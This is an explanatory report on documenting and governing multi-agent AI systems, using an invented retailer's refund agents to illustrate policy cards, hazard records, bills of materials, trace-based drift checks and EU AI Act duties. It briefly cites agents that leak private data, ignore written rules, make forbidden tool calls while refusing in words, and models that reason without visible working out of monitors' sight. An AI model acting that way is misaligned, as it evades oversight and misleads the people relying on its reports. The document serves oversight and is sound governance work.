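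With 14 days' notice, the retailer could have run the test parcels on the new version before the switch. But a duty to give notice is hard to enforce if nobody can detect a breach, so the retailer needs both the contract term and the daily count.

### Openness, trade secrets and security

The courier company may have good reasons not to name its model. Competitors could learn about its suppliers and costs, and an attacker could prepare text known to mislead that model. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping secret the thresholds that trigger certain automatic stops, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

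Secrecy also harms the people who rely on the agent. The retailer cannot judge the risk of sharing a supplier if it does not know who the supplier is, and a customer cannot challenge a delivery report without knowing where it came from. Reid and colleagues do not expect companies to open their agents to full inspection, but favour shared monitoring and, where possible, proof of a particular fact without the details behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its account balance.

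Layered access applies the same idea to documents. A2A already supports a simple version, in which an agent can offer a fuller card to callers who log in, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes. The courier company could use four layers.

| Reader (invented) | What the courier company discloses |
|---|---|
| Anyone | What Claims does, who runs it and how to report an error |
| A retailer that has logged in | The meaning of each status, query limits and planned downtime |
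| A retailer under contract | Data retention, changes of model and whether the two companies share a model supplier |
| An auditor bound to confidentiality | The model's name, its instructions, test results and incident records |

The auditor could compare the two companies' suppliers and report only whether they are the same. If they are, the retailer learns which supplier the courier company uses, because it knows its own. Otherwise, it can rule out only that one supplier. The courier company has to accept this loss of secrecy for the retailer to assess the risk.

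Layers also cannot control what agents reveal in conversation. Reid and colleagues note that agents told to keep information private routinely disclose it while being helpful, for instance when they explain a decision. Claims replies using a fixed form that has no field for an explanation, which limits this risk.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as the model's instructions. It is much harder to justify for the name of a responsible contact or how long the courier keeps a postcode, because an attacker gains little from those facts and a customer who wants to correct a false delivery report needs the contact. The retailer should therefore list the courier's contact on its own page for customers and state there that another company's agent may supply evidence in their case.

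## Keeping the documents machine-readable and accurate

When the courier company replaced the model behind Claims, the ecosystem sheet's entry "different language models" became false, although nobody had edited the sheet. Drift is a mismatch like this that develops between a document and the system it describes. Prose is especially prone to drift because software can't easily compare a sentence with a setting. If the card has a field for the automatic refund limit, with the value 100, a program can check it against the refund tool's setting every night.

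Structured fields also make changes easier to find. A program can list every field that differs between two versions of a card, but if the card is written in prose, a reader has to decide whether new wording changes the meaning. Yet Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that most published cards are PDFs or web pages, and that few include a running record of failures and fixes.

### Fields to generate and fields to write

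Much of a card's content already exists elsewhere in the company. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that the process that builds each software release should fill in the card automatically, taking model versions from the model registry, hosting details from deployment files, and known hazards from the fault-tracking system. The invented retailer could divide its fields this way.

| Field | Source software can read (invented) | What a person decides |
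|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Settings of the software that calls the model | Whether to accept a new version |
| Agents allowed to call a tool | Permission list on the tool's server | Whether each agent needs the tool |
| Refund limits | Settings of the refund tool | What the limits should be |
| Accountable owner | Company register of people and roles | Whether this person has the authority to answer for the agent |
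| Instruction or data | None | The whole entry |
| Purpose and finishing conditions | None | The whole entry |

A fully generated card would always match the system, even when the system is wrong. If a developer typed €1,000 instead of €100 as the automatic limit, the next card would list €1,000, and comparing the card with the system would not reveal the mistake. The retailer therefore stores two values for each limit. A person enters and signs the approved value, and software reads the actual value from the refund tool. A difference between them blocks the release.

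### The ten sections of a Policy Card

*Policy Cards* proposes a format for the approved rules. Each card is a file in JSON, a common text format made of named fields. A schema requires each card to have ten sections.

| Section | Contents | Refund system (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner and dates | Refund rules 3.1.0; head of refunds; valid from 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
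| `scope` | Use, people involved and jurisdictions | Refund requests from customers in the EU |
| `applicable_policies` | Laws and internal policies that apply | The retailer's refund policy |
| `controls` | Rules for actions, with any exceptions | The approval rule below |
| `obligations` | Things that must always happen in certain conditions | Tell the customer when a case goes to an employee |
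| `monitoring` | Events to log, warning signs and review dates | Log every refund call; review every 30 days |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review | 95% of approvals within eight working hours; any agent payment above €1,000 |
| `change_management` | Who approves a change and how to undo it | Two signatures; return to the previous version |
| `assurance_mapping` | Codes that link the card to laws and standards | Chosen by the compliance team |
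| `references` | Related documents | The system card and the ecosystem sheet |

A rule in the `controls` section names a subject (who acts), an action, a resource (what the action affects), a condition and an effect. The effect must be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`. None of these matches the retailer's "allow and report" grade exactly, so that grade would use `allow` with an obligation to report. This invented rule covers refunds that need approval.

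```json
{
  "id": "AR-REFUND-APPROVAL",
  "subject": "payments-01",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "resource": "refund",
  "condition": "order_refund_total > 100 AND order_refund_total <= 1000 AND approval_valid == false",
  "effect": "require_escalation",
  "evidence_required": ["order_refund_total", "approval_number"]
}
```

The total covers the whole order, as the refund tool's own limits do. The last part of the condition prevents a refund that an employee has just approved from going back for approval again. The retailer needs three more rules for the order limits: allow a total up to €100, allow a larger total up to €1,000 with a valid approval, and deny any total above €1,000.

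A validator then rejects any file with missing or unknown sections, badly formed identifiers or dates, or an effect other than the three permitted ones. The card can't expire before it takes effect, and the retailer must keep its logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. The evidence fields under `monitoring` must match those that the rules and obligations use. The card must also list at least one failure that triggers an immediate review and at least one code in each category of `assurance_mapping`.

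### A valid file and an enforced rule

A file can pass all these checks and still contain a bad rule. The published excerpt of the schema allows any text as a condition, so the validator would accept a limit of 1,000 that should have been 100.

The listed checks also don't test for gaps or conflicts between rules. The main example in *Policy Cards* is an agent that makes bank payments, and the paper prints three of its rules. One allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to someone the customer has paid before. Another escalates payments of 1,000 or more to a new recipient, as well as payments that show various warning signs. The third denies payments after a failed identity check or a match with a sanctions list, among other reasons. An ordinary payment of 500 to a new recipient fits none of the three. If a customer has failed the identity check and has a high risk score, one rule requires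 escalation and another requires denial. The paper prints only a selection of the rules, so the full card may cover these cases.

The retailer can test its own rules for such faults by trying order totals of €100, €100.01, €1,000 and €1,000.01, each with and without a valid approval. Each of the eight cases should match exactly one rule. The limits on a customer's running total and the rule for conflicting evidence need further tests.

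Rules have no effect until software applies them. *Policy Cards* relies on the agent to read its own card, or on a gateway between the agent and its tools to apply the rules. It leaves translating the cards into the languages that existing access-control software uses for future work. An agent that reads its own card is following a written instruction, which agents sometimes disregard. The bank example sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that violate the policy. If a gateway checked every payment, violations of the rules it could check should be close to zero. At the retailer, a rate of 1% would be up to 100 refunds a month.

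The paper's evidence is worked examples: the bank agent, a medical triage assistant and, in less detail, a military planning assistant. They show that the format can express quite different rules, but the paper does not measure whether agents with a Policy Card break fewer rules or whether auditors find more faults. The retailer therefore keeps separate dates for when the file last passed the validator and when the refund tool last passed its test calls.

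### Hazard numbers and release gates

While rules of this kind describe what should happen, the Hazard-Aware System Card from Sidhpurwala and colleagues also records what has gone wrong or could go wrong. Its three essential parts are a blueprint of the system, a list of hazards with the safeguards against each, and a record of the security and safety problems fixed in the current version.

Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of "ASH" (AI Safety Hazard), the year of discovery and a running number. The scheme is based on the CVE system, which gives publicly known software security flaws a common number. No central body issues ASH numbers, so each organisation would assign its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion, but consider it better than having no numbers.

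The worked example is a health chatbot that gave dangerous advice when users framed medical questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team assigns the problem a number, and engineers change a filter and the chatbot's instructions. The team then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with a change log that lists the hazard, the fix and the affected parts of the card. The sample log skips from version 1.0 to 1.2, so a reader can't tell what changed in between, but a validator could easily catch the gap.

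The card is a JSON file. During each build, software fills it in, checks it against a schema, signs it and produces a readable web page. The software can also produce a fuller page for staff and a shorter one for the public from the same data. Other software can use the file as a release gate, an automatic check that can stop a new version from going live. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest blocking a release if the card has no security contact, if a hazard has no mitigation status, or if a safeguard has gone back to an older version.

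A gate that only checks that a field is filled in will accept "mitigated" whether or not the mitigation works. Suppose the invented retailer lists the hazard that several small refunds on one order could avoid the approval limit, and its gate requires a test result as well as a status. In the test, Payments requests two €90 refunds for the same coat, and the refund tool must refuse the second unless the request includes an approval number.

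Gates also run only when the retailer releases something, so they miss changes that other companies make to Claims or the refund tool. Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer sample code for generating cards but no measurements of how well the gates work.

### What bills of materials list

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency and partners in other countries, compares it to a list of ingredients. If someone finds a flaw in a software package, the retailer can search its bills of materials to see which of its systems contain that package. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), ordinary bills of materials don't fully cover models and datasets, which led to proposals for AI versions.

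The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared how they cover fields that matter for a model's security. The last column applies some of these fields to the refund system, which uses a model hosted by its provider.

| Information about a model | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 | Refund system (invented) |
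|---|---|---|---|
| Name, identifier and version | Yes | Yes | Model M, release of 3 November 2026 |
| Hash of each file | No clear counterpart | Yes | Unknown |
| Inventory of every file | No clear counterpart | Yes | Unknown |
| Signatures for the released files | No clear counterpart | No clear counterpart | Unknown |

The retailer can't fill in most of the last column because it never receives the model's files. Under CISA's guidance, authors should mark unknown information explicitly, so that a reader doesn't mistake a blank for "none". The same practice would help in a system card. If the courier company had refused to name the model behind Claims, for example, the retailer should have written "unknown".

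SPDX 3.0 has profiles for AI and datasets, but Pepe and D'Amici (2026) report in *AIGen* that tools for producing files that use them are still scarce. Their own tool collects the information with fixed search rules and language models. Automatic collection doesn't guarantee accuracy. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated CycloneDX files from models' public pages on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It checked that software could read each file and that the expected top-level fields were present, so a file could pass with a wrong licence copied from the model's page.

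The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's voluntary guidelines (2026) come closer to describing whole systems. They group the fields of an AI bill of materials into seven clusters, one of which covers the system as a whole. That cluster has a field for data flows between components, including the protocols that agents use. The retailer could record there that Evidence reaches Claims through A2A. But none of the cluster's nine fields covers who may instruct whom or which refunds need approval, so the retailer would still need a system card.

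This may change with CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026. The new version is meant to record an agent's observed behaviour as well as its declared behaviour, which includes its permitted actions, its tools and the points where a person must approve. According to the announcement, an agent can write the record of observed behaviour itself, for a test suite or an assessor to verify. For refunds, the tool's log would be a better source than the agent's record.

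### Keeping the records of completed runs

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that researchers who publish a score for an agent also publish the records behind it. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task, and its record includes the task and its environment, which agent acted, every message and tool call, the results, any files, the timing, and how the run ended. The card also names the rules used to compute the score from these records. A "drops manifest" lists the runs and fields that each score left out.

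Masters and colleagues looked at 50 popular software repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. This omission can change a comparison between systems. In one case, two systems used the same version of GPT-4o on a programming test of 500 tasks. One failed to submit an answer for 50 tasks and the other for four. The gap between their scores was 15.6 percentage points if missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 if they were excluded.

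The retailer faces the same choice in its monthly report. Suppose the agents handle 9,200 of 10,000 requests correctly and 300 wrongly, and never finish the other 500. Their success rate is 92% of all requests or 96.8% of finished ones. The card should give the success rate along with the rule for counting unfinished requests.

People can also find things in old records that nobody was originally looking for. Masters and colleagues reanalysed a published safety test in which 4,855 of the agents' written responses had been judged safe. In 1,002 of these cases (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, usually while refusing the request in words. They could find this only because the test's designers had published the tool calls. In another set of records, the median failed run used about seven times as many tokens as the median successful one. The retailer could watch for unusually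 long runs, although length may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

Masters and colleagues chose the releases for these reanalyses because their records were detailed enough, so other releases may yield less. They also note that a rollout card can't prevent selective reporting. For a business, customers' data in the records is a further problem. The retailer deletes its traces after 13 months, so it keeps the monthly counts, the counting rules and a list of what it deleted, but nobody can then recount the results under a different rule.

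### When the card needs a new version

Some changes should prompt a new version of the card before they go live, but events such as incidents can only prompt one afterwards. The retailer uses this list.

| Event (invented) | Entries to review | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions for an agent | Agent record, autonomy level and test results | The agent's owner and a tester |
| New tool, definition or permission | Tool entry, reach table and data map | The head of refunds and the software team |
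| New refund or approval limit | Rules, test cases and the reviewer's hours | The head of refunds and the finance team |
| Change announced by the courier company | Ecosystem sheet and test parcels | The contacts at both companies |
| Incident or undeclared link | Every affected entry and the list of hazards | The duty manager and the head of refunds |
| Departure of a named person | Owner, deputy and contact details | The successor and the head of refunds |

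Each change needs two signatures because the person who made it may miss their own mistake when checking it. The change log gives the date, the reason, the old and new values, and both names. Temporary exceptions also go in the log. *Policy Cards* requires each exception to have an approver, a justification and a time limit, such as the 12 hours it allows remote clinics in its medical example. If the retailer raises the daily limit on courier queries for the week before Christmas, the old limit should return automatically when the week ends.

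The retailer records the card's version number in every trace and keeps old versions, so an auditor can check a €640 refund from March against the rules in force at the time instead of December's.

An expiry date helps catch changes that none of the listed events would reveal. The retailer's card expires after six months unless its owners review it. Deciding what happens then is difficult. Requiring approval for every automatic refund until the card was renewed would give the reviewer about 920 extra hours of work a month. Instead, when the card expires, the retailer blocks all new releases and alerts the head of refunds, while existing limits continue to apply. If a month passes without a review, the duty manager must decide whether to stop the system.

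### Comparing the card with a month of traces

The drift check compares the links on the card with those in the traces. A link connects an agent to a tool or to another agent, and a request and its reply count as one link. The invented refund card lists eight links, four to tools and four between agents. The courier query accounts for two, because Evidence calls a tool that exchanges messages with Claims. The traces from one month contain nine links.

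| Link (invented) | On the card | In the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and customer messaging | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence and order lookup | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence and courier query | Yes | Yes |
| Payments and refund tool | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinator and Intake | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinator and Evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinator and Payments | Yes | No |
| Evidence and Claims | Yes | Yes |
| Intake and order lookup | No | Yes |
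| Evidence and Payments | No | Yes |

If *L* is the set of links on the card and *O* the set in the traces, the two error rates are

undeclared = |*O* \ *L*| / |*O*| = 2/9 ≈ 22%

unused = |*L* \ *O*| / |*L*| = 1/8 = 12.5%

where *O* \ *L* means the links in *O* that are not in *L*, and the bars count them. The rates have different denominators because one is a share of what happened and the other is a share of what the card permits. They are useful for following one system over time but are a poor measure of danger, since an undeclared link to the refund tool would matter more than several to the order lookup.

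The link between Intake and the order lookup could have several causes. A developer may have given Intake access for a test and forgotten to remove it. Someone may have sensibly let Intake check order numbers while the customer is still in the chat, but not updated the card. An attacker may be using Intake to look up other people's orders. Or the trace may have recorded one of Evidence's calls under the wrong name. The calls and the login they used should help staff tell which of these happened.

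The other two differences are that Evidence now sends cases straight to Payments and Coordinator no longer does. They probably have the same cause, perhaps a developer removing a step to save time. If Payments treats these messages as instructions, Evidence can now start refunds, even though it also reads replies from another company's agent. Together with Intake's new access, this raises the number of agent-tool pairs reachable directly or through other agents from 8 to 10 of 16.

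Nobody has approved the two links, so simply adding them to the card would be the wrong way to fix the drift. The retailer removes Intake's access until the head of refunds decides whether Intake needs it. Staff restore the route through Coordinator before cutting the link between Evidence and Payments, because cutting it first would stop all refunds.

An unused link may be a permission that the retailer can withdraw, but it may also be one that agents rarely need. If a link is used on average once in 10,000 cases, the chance that it doesn't appear in a month is

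(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

Over three months, the chance falls to about 5%. The retailer therefore waits three months before removing an unused link, unless the link gives access to money or personal data and nobody can explain why it exists.

Traces also miss several kinds of drift. They don't show permissions that nobody used, so the retailer also compares the card with the access settings. If Evidence started sending customers' names to Claims, the link would still match the card, and only a check of the messages' contents would reveal the change. The traces may also miss influence through shared files, agents that staff built privately, and whatever happens inside Claims. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model does. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could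 solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about six minutes for earlier models.

Records from outside the agents can fill some of these gaps. Each month, the retailer compares the payment numbers in its traces with the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 8,015 refunds and the traces contain 8,000, staff have 15 refunds to explain, even if every link in the traces matches the card.

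## Matching the record to laws and standards

A system card can match the traces perfectly and still leave out something the law requires. Training a very powerful model brings different legal duties from building or using a particular system. The retailer chose Model M for its agents but did not train it, so it has only the duties that come with building or using a system. Most organisations that run multi-agent systems are in the same position.

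### Duties on model developers

Three US states have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

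None of these laws binds a retailer, however large its revenue, unless it develops a frontier model.

The EU AI Act also has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether it poses "systemic risk". If the model does, its provider must consider agentic uses when managing risks. A company that tunes somebody else's model usually avoids these duties, because Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating it as the provider of a new model only if the tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

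### Why classification depends on use

For organisations that build or use a particular system, the AI Act's main documentation duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates:

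- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I)

The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Shop refunds are not among them, so the refund system is almost certainly not high-risk.

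The number of agents does not determine whether a system is high-risk. The Commission applies the ordinary rules for AI systems and models to agents and does not treat them as a separate category. For example, a single agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while a team of twenty that only handles refunds would not.

However, a system's use can change while its software stays the same. Suppose the retailer starts using the agents' records of past refunds to decide which customers may pay in instalments. Annex III lists assessing a person's creditworthiness under "essential services", although it exempts detecting financial fraud. Or suppose Coordinator uses the planted test requests to rate the employees who approve refunds, which Annex III lists under employment because it evaluates workers' performance.

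For this reason, the Agentic AI Foundation advises companies to document both what an agent does and where its output will be used. The retailer's purpose entry could read "refund decisions only; not for credit or staff evaluation". Anyone who wanted to reuse the records would have to change the card first, which should prompt a legal check.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has not settled how to count agents. An agent will typically be an AI system in its own right, so the refund system could legally be one system or four. If it were four, the retailer might argue that only the agent assessing credit needed full documentation. That would be risky if that agent relied on the other three, so documenting all four together is safer.

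### What a high-risk system would need

Suppose the retailer uses its four agents to decide who may pay in instalments. Because it built the system, the retailer would be its provider, as it probably is for Intake. Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it would also be the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. If it had bought the finished system, the seller would have most of the duties below.

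**Technical documentation.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 11*, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. The minimum contents, listed in *Annex IV*, include the system's purpose and version, its architecture, third-party models and tools, human oversight, security measures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Two items are especially relevant to multi-agent systems. The provider must explain how software components "build on or feed into each other", which covers the four agents, and how the system interacts with AI systems outside it, which covers Claims.

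Companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of up to €150 million may provide this information in a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up.

**Logs.** *Article 12* requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specify whether logs must include messages between agents, but a log of final decisions alone would rarely show which agent introduced an error.

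**Instructions for use.** *Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer information that includes the system's purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, planned changes and oversight measures, and how to collect and interpret its logs. A retailer that bought a system could copy much of this into its own card, but would have to add details of its own staff, limits and connections.

**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no maximum time for stopping the system. An employee could reverse a wrong refusal of credit the next day but could not recall a refund,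 so the two uses need different forms of oversight even if the same agents handle both.

**Deployers' duties.** *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer's calculation of reviewers' hours would be good evidence of support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The retailer keeps its traces for 13 months. It would have to tell customers that it was using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

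**Monitoring.** *Article 72* requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. The nightly test parcels and the daily count of "held" replies from Claims are examples of such monitoring. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

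**Serious incidents.** *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers an incident must inform the provider first. Under draft Commission guidance described by the law firm Freshfields, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

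Article 73 also affects the escalation entry. During an investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The duty manager could still stop the agents, but staff would have to notify the authorities before trying new instructions on the faulty system.

### Two complications with the dates

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But the reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so the duty will probably have little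 practical effect before December 2027.

The second complication is that the Act covers a high-risk system that went into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is either an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change to the system's purpose. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

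Whether the Act applies could therefore depend on the card's version history. If the instalment system started in November 2027 and never changed, it would probably stay outside the high-risk rules. But if the retailer gave Evidence access to customers' bank records in March 2028, an authority could reasonably treat that as a significant change. The retailer would need to show what the system looked like before and after.

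### Rules that already apply to refunds

Some legal duties apply to the refund system even though it is not high-risk. The Act's prohibitions cover all AI systems, and the Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. If Intake exploited customers' age or distress to make them drop valid claims, and this caused significant harm, the retailer could be breaking the law. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that providers and deployers must help their staff understand AI, although they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

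*Article 50* requires the notice that Intake already gives in its first message. It also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. It probably covers Intake's messages. The retailer should find out whether Model M's developer already adds a mark, and record on the card who is responsible for the marking.

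The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 30 requires most large companies to record which kinds of personal data they process, for what purpose, who receives them and, where possible, when they will delete them. The retailer's data map has fields for all of these. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Refusing a refund may have such an effect, depending on the amount and the customer's circumstances, so the retailer benefits from letting every customer ask for a person.

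Deployers in the United States may have duties under other state laws. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) mentions requirements for documentation, disclosure and impact assessments in Colorado, California and Texas.

### Standards and voluntary frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate for the courier company would be evidence that it has a process for managing changes to Claims, but not that Claims reports deliveries correctly.

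The US standards agency NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its provisions include keeping an inventory of AI systems and having ways to deactivate a system that behaves differently from its intended use. The agent inventory and the stop mechanism on the refund card would meet these provisions fairly directly. But the framework predates most current agents and has no specific provisions for messages between them.

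NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The agency requested comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves and receive authorisation. The announcement describes plans and does not include a standard that a deployer could follow.

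A separate NIST project may be more useful for writing cards. Partnership on AI describes an early draft of the project's template for documenting AI systems and data. A universal template would define shared fields, and "profiles" would adapt them to sectors such as finance or healthcare. Companies that discussed the draft with NIST also wanted plain-language examples. A retail profile could define "refund limit" once, so an auditor wouldn't have to learn each company's meaning. However, the shared fields will help with message rules only if someone includes those rules.

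Singapore has gone further on agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, announced a guide for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build their own or use someone else's. The guide covers limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

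Following the guide is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the recommendations in the Australian report are also voluntary. Two companies can make any of them binding between themselves by contract. For example, the retailer could require the courier company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

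### From card fields to clauses

This table matches the card to the closest binding rule. AI Act clauses apply only to high-risk systems unless the last column shows otherwise, so most of them don't bind the refund system.

| Part of the card | Closest clause | Is it clearly required? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, provider and version | AI Act, Annex IV(1)(a) | Yes |
| A record for each agent | Annex IV(2)(c), on architecture | Partly; no separate record or owner for each agent |
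| Autonomy level | Article 14(3), on oversight suited to the level of autonomy | No; the Act has no scale |
| Tools and permissions | Annex IV(1)(b), 2(a) and 2(h), on outside software, third-party tools and security | Partly; no list of which agent may call which tool |
| Reach through other agents | None | No |
| Agent-to-agent message rules, including instruction or data | Annex IV(2)(c) | No; the clause covers how components fit together |
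| Notice to customers | Article 50(1) and (5) | Yes, also for refunds |
| Data map | GDPR, Article 30 | Yes for personal data, also for refunds |
| Origin of synthetic training data | Annex IV(2)(d), on the provenance of training data | Yes |
| Origin of stored summaries | None | No |
| Human oversight and stop mechanism | Article 14(4); Annex IV(2)(e) | Yes, but no approval limit or stop time |
| Escalation deadline, default and deputy | None | No |
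| Links to outside agents | Annex IV(1)(b); Articles 25(4) and 72(2) | Yes, but not every term of an ecosystem sheet |
| Trace | Articles 12 and 26(6) | Yes, but the choice of events is mostly open |
| Tests and changes | Annex IV(2)(g) and (6) | Yes |
| Incident notices | Articles 26(5) and 73 | Yes |

Article 25(4) is the closest the Act comes to requiring an ecosystem sheet. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. For the instalment system, this could give the retailer a stronger basis for demanding to know which model Claims uses, but for refunds the retailer has to negotiate for that information.

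"No" in the last column means that no clause clearly requires the field. A regulator could still reasonably decide that explaining how four agents "feed into each other" requires stating which messages are instructions. The oversight requirements are open to a similar reading, because an employee can hardly supervise Coordinator without knowing that it can reach the refund tool through Payments. If the four agents count as four AI systems, their messages are also interactions between AI systems, which Article 72 covers where relevant.

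The retailer can store the clause numbers next to each field, as Policy Cards do in their `assurance_mapping` section. A clause number shows why a field exists but not whether the entry is good enough. The retailer also needs several fields that no clause clearly requires. Without them, the card would lose the rule that stops Coordinator from treating a customer's remark about a phone call as approval for an €80 refund.

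## What published documentation discloses and whether it helps

When the law does not require a field, a company can decide whether to fill it in and whether to publish it. Developers of AI agents often publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey of their public documents.

### What 30 agent products disclose

The Index has 45 fields for each of 30 products. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept the agents that are general-purpose, usable without programming, and either popular or from a major developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat products, five work mainly through a browser, and thirteen are platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. The researchers used only public sources and did not test how the agents behave. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries,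 but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments.

No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). In the eight safety fields, which cover matters such as containment, internal test results and outside testing, 135 of 240 entries were empty (56%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one each.

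| Finding | Products, out of 30 | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card specific to the agent | 4 | Whether the tests resemble a particular company's use |
| No published internal safety results | 25 | Whether the developer ran tests and kept the results private |
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 | What the product does in practice |
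| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | How long a stop takes |
| Published results on capability tests | 9 | Whether the same product is safe |

The count of four system cards is somewhat generous. Elsewhere, the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card, and its entry for Claude Code cites a section of the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for AI disclosure predates August 2026, when the EU began to require notices, so disclosure may have improved since.

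A documented stop can also be less selective than an operator needs. On some of the business platforms, operators can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the retailer would have to shut down Intake to stop Payments.

The business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty compared with 44% for chat products. This is partly because their customers choose the tools and limits. HubSpot, for example, lets a business decide whether an agent's actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model, so neither could write a complete system card alone.

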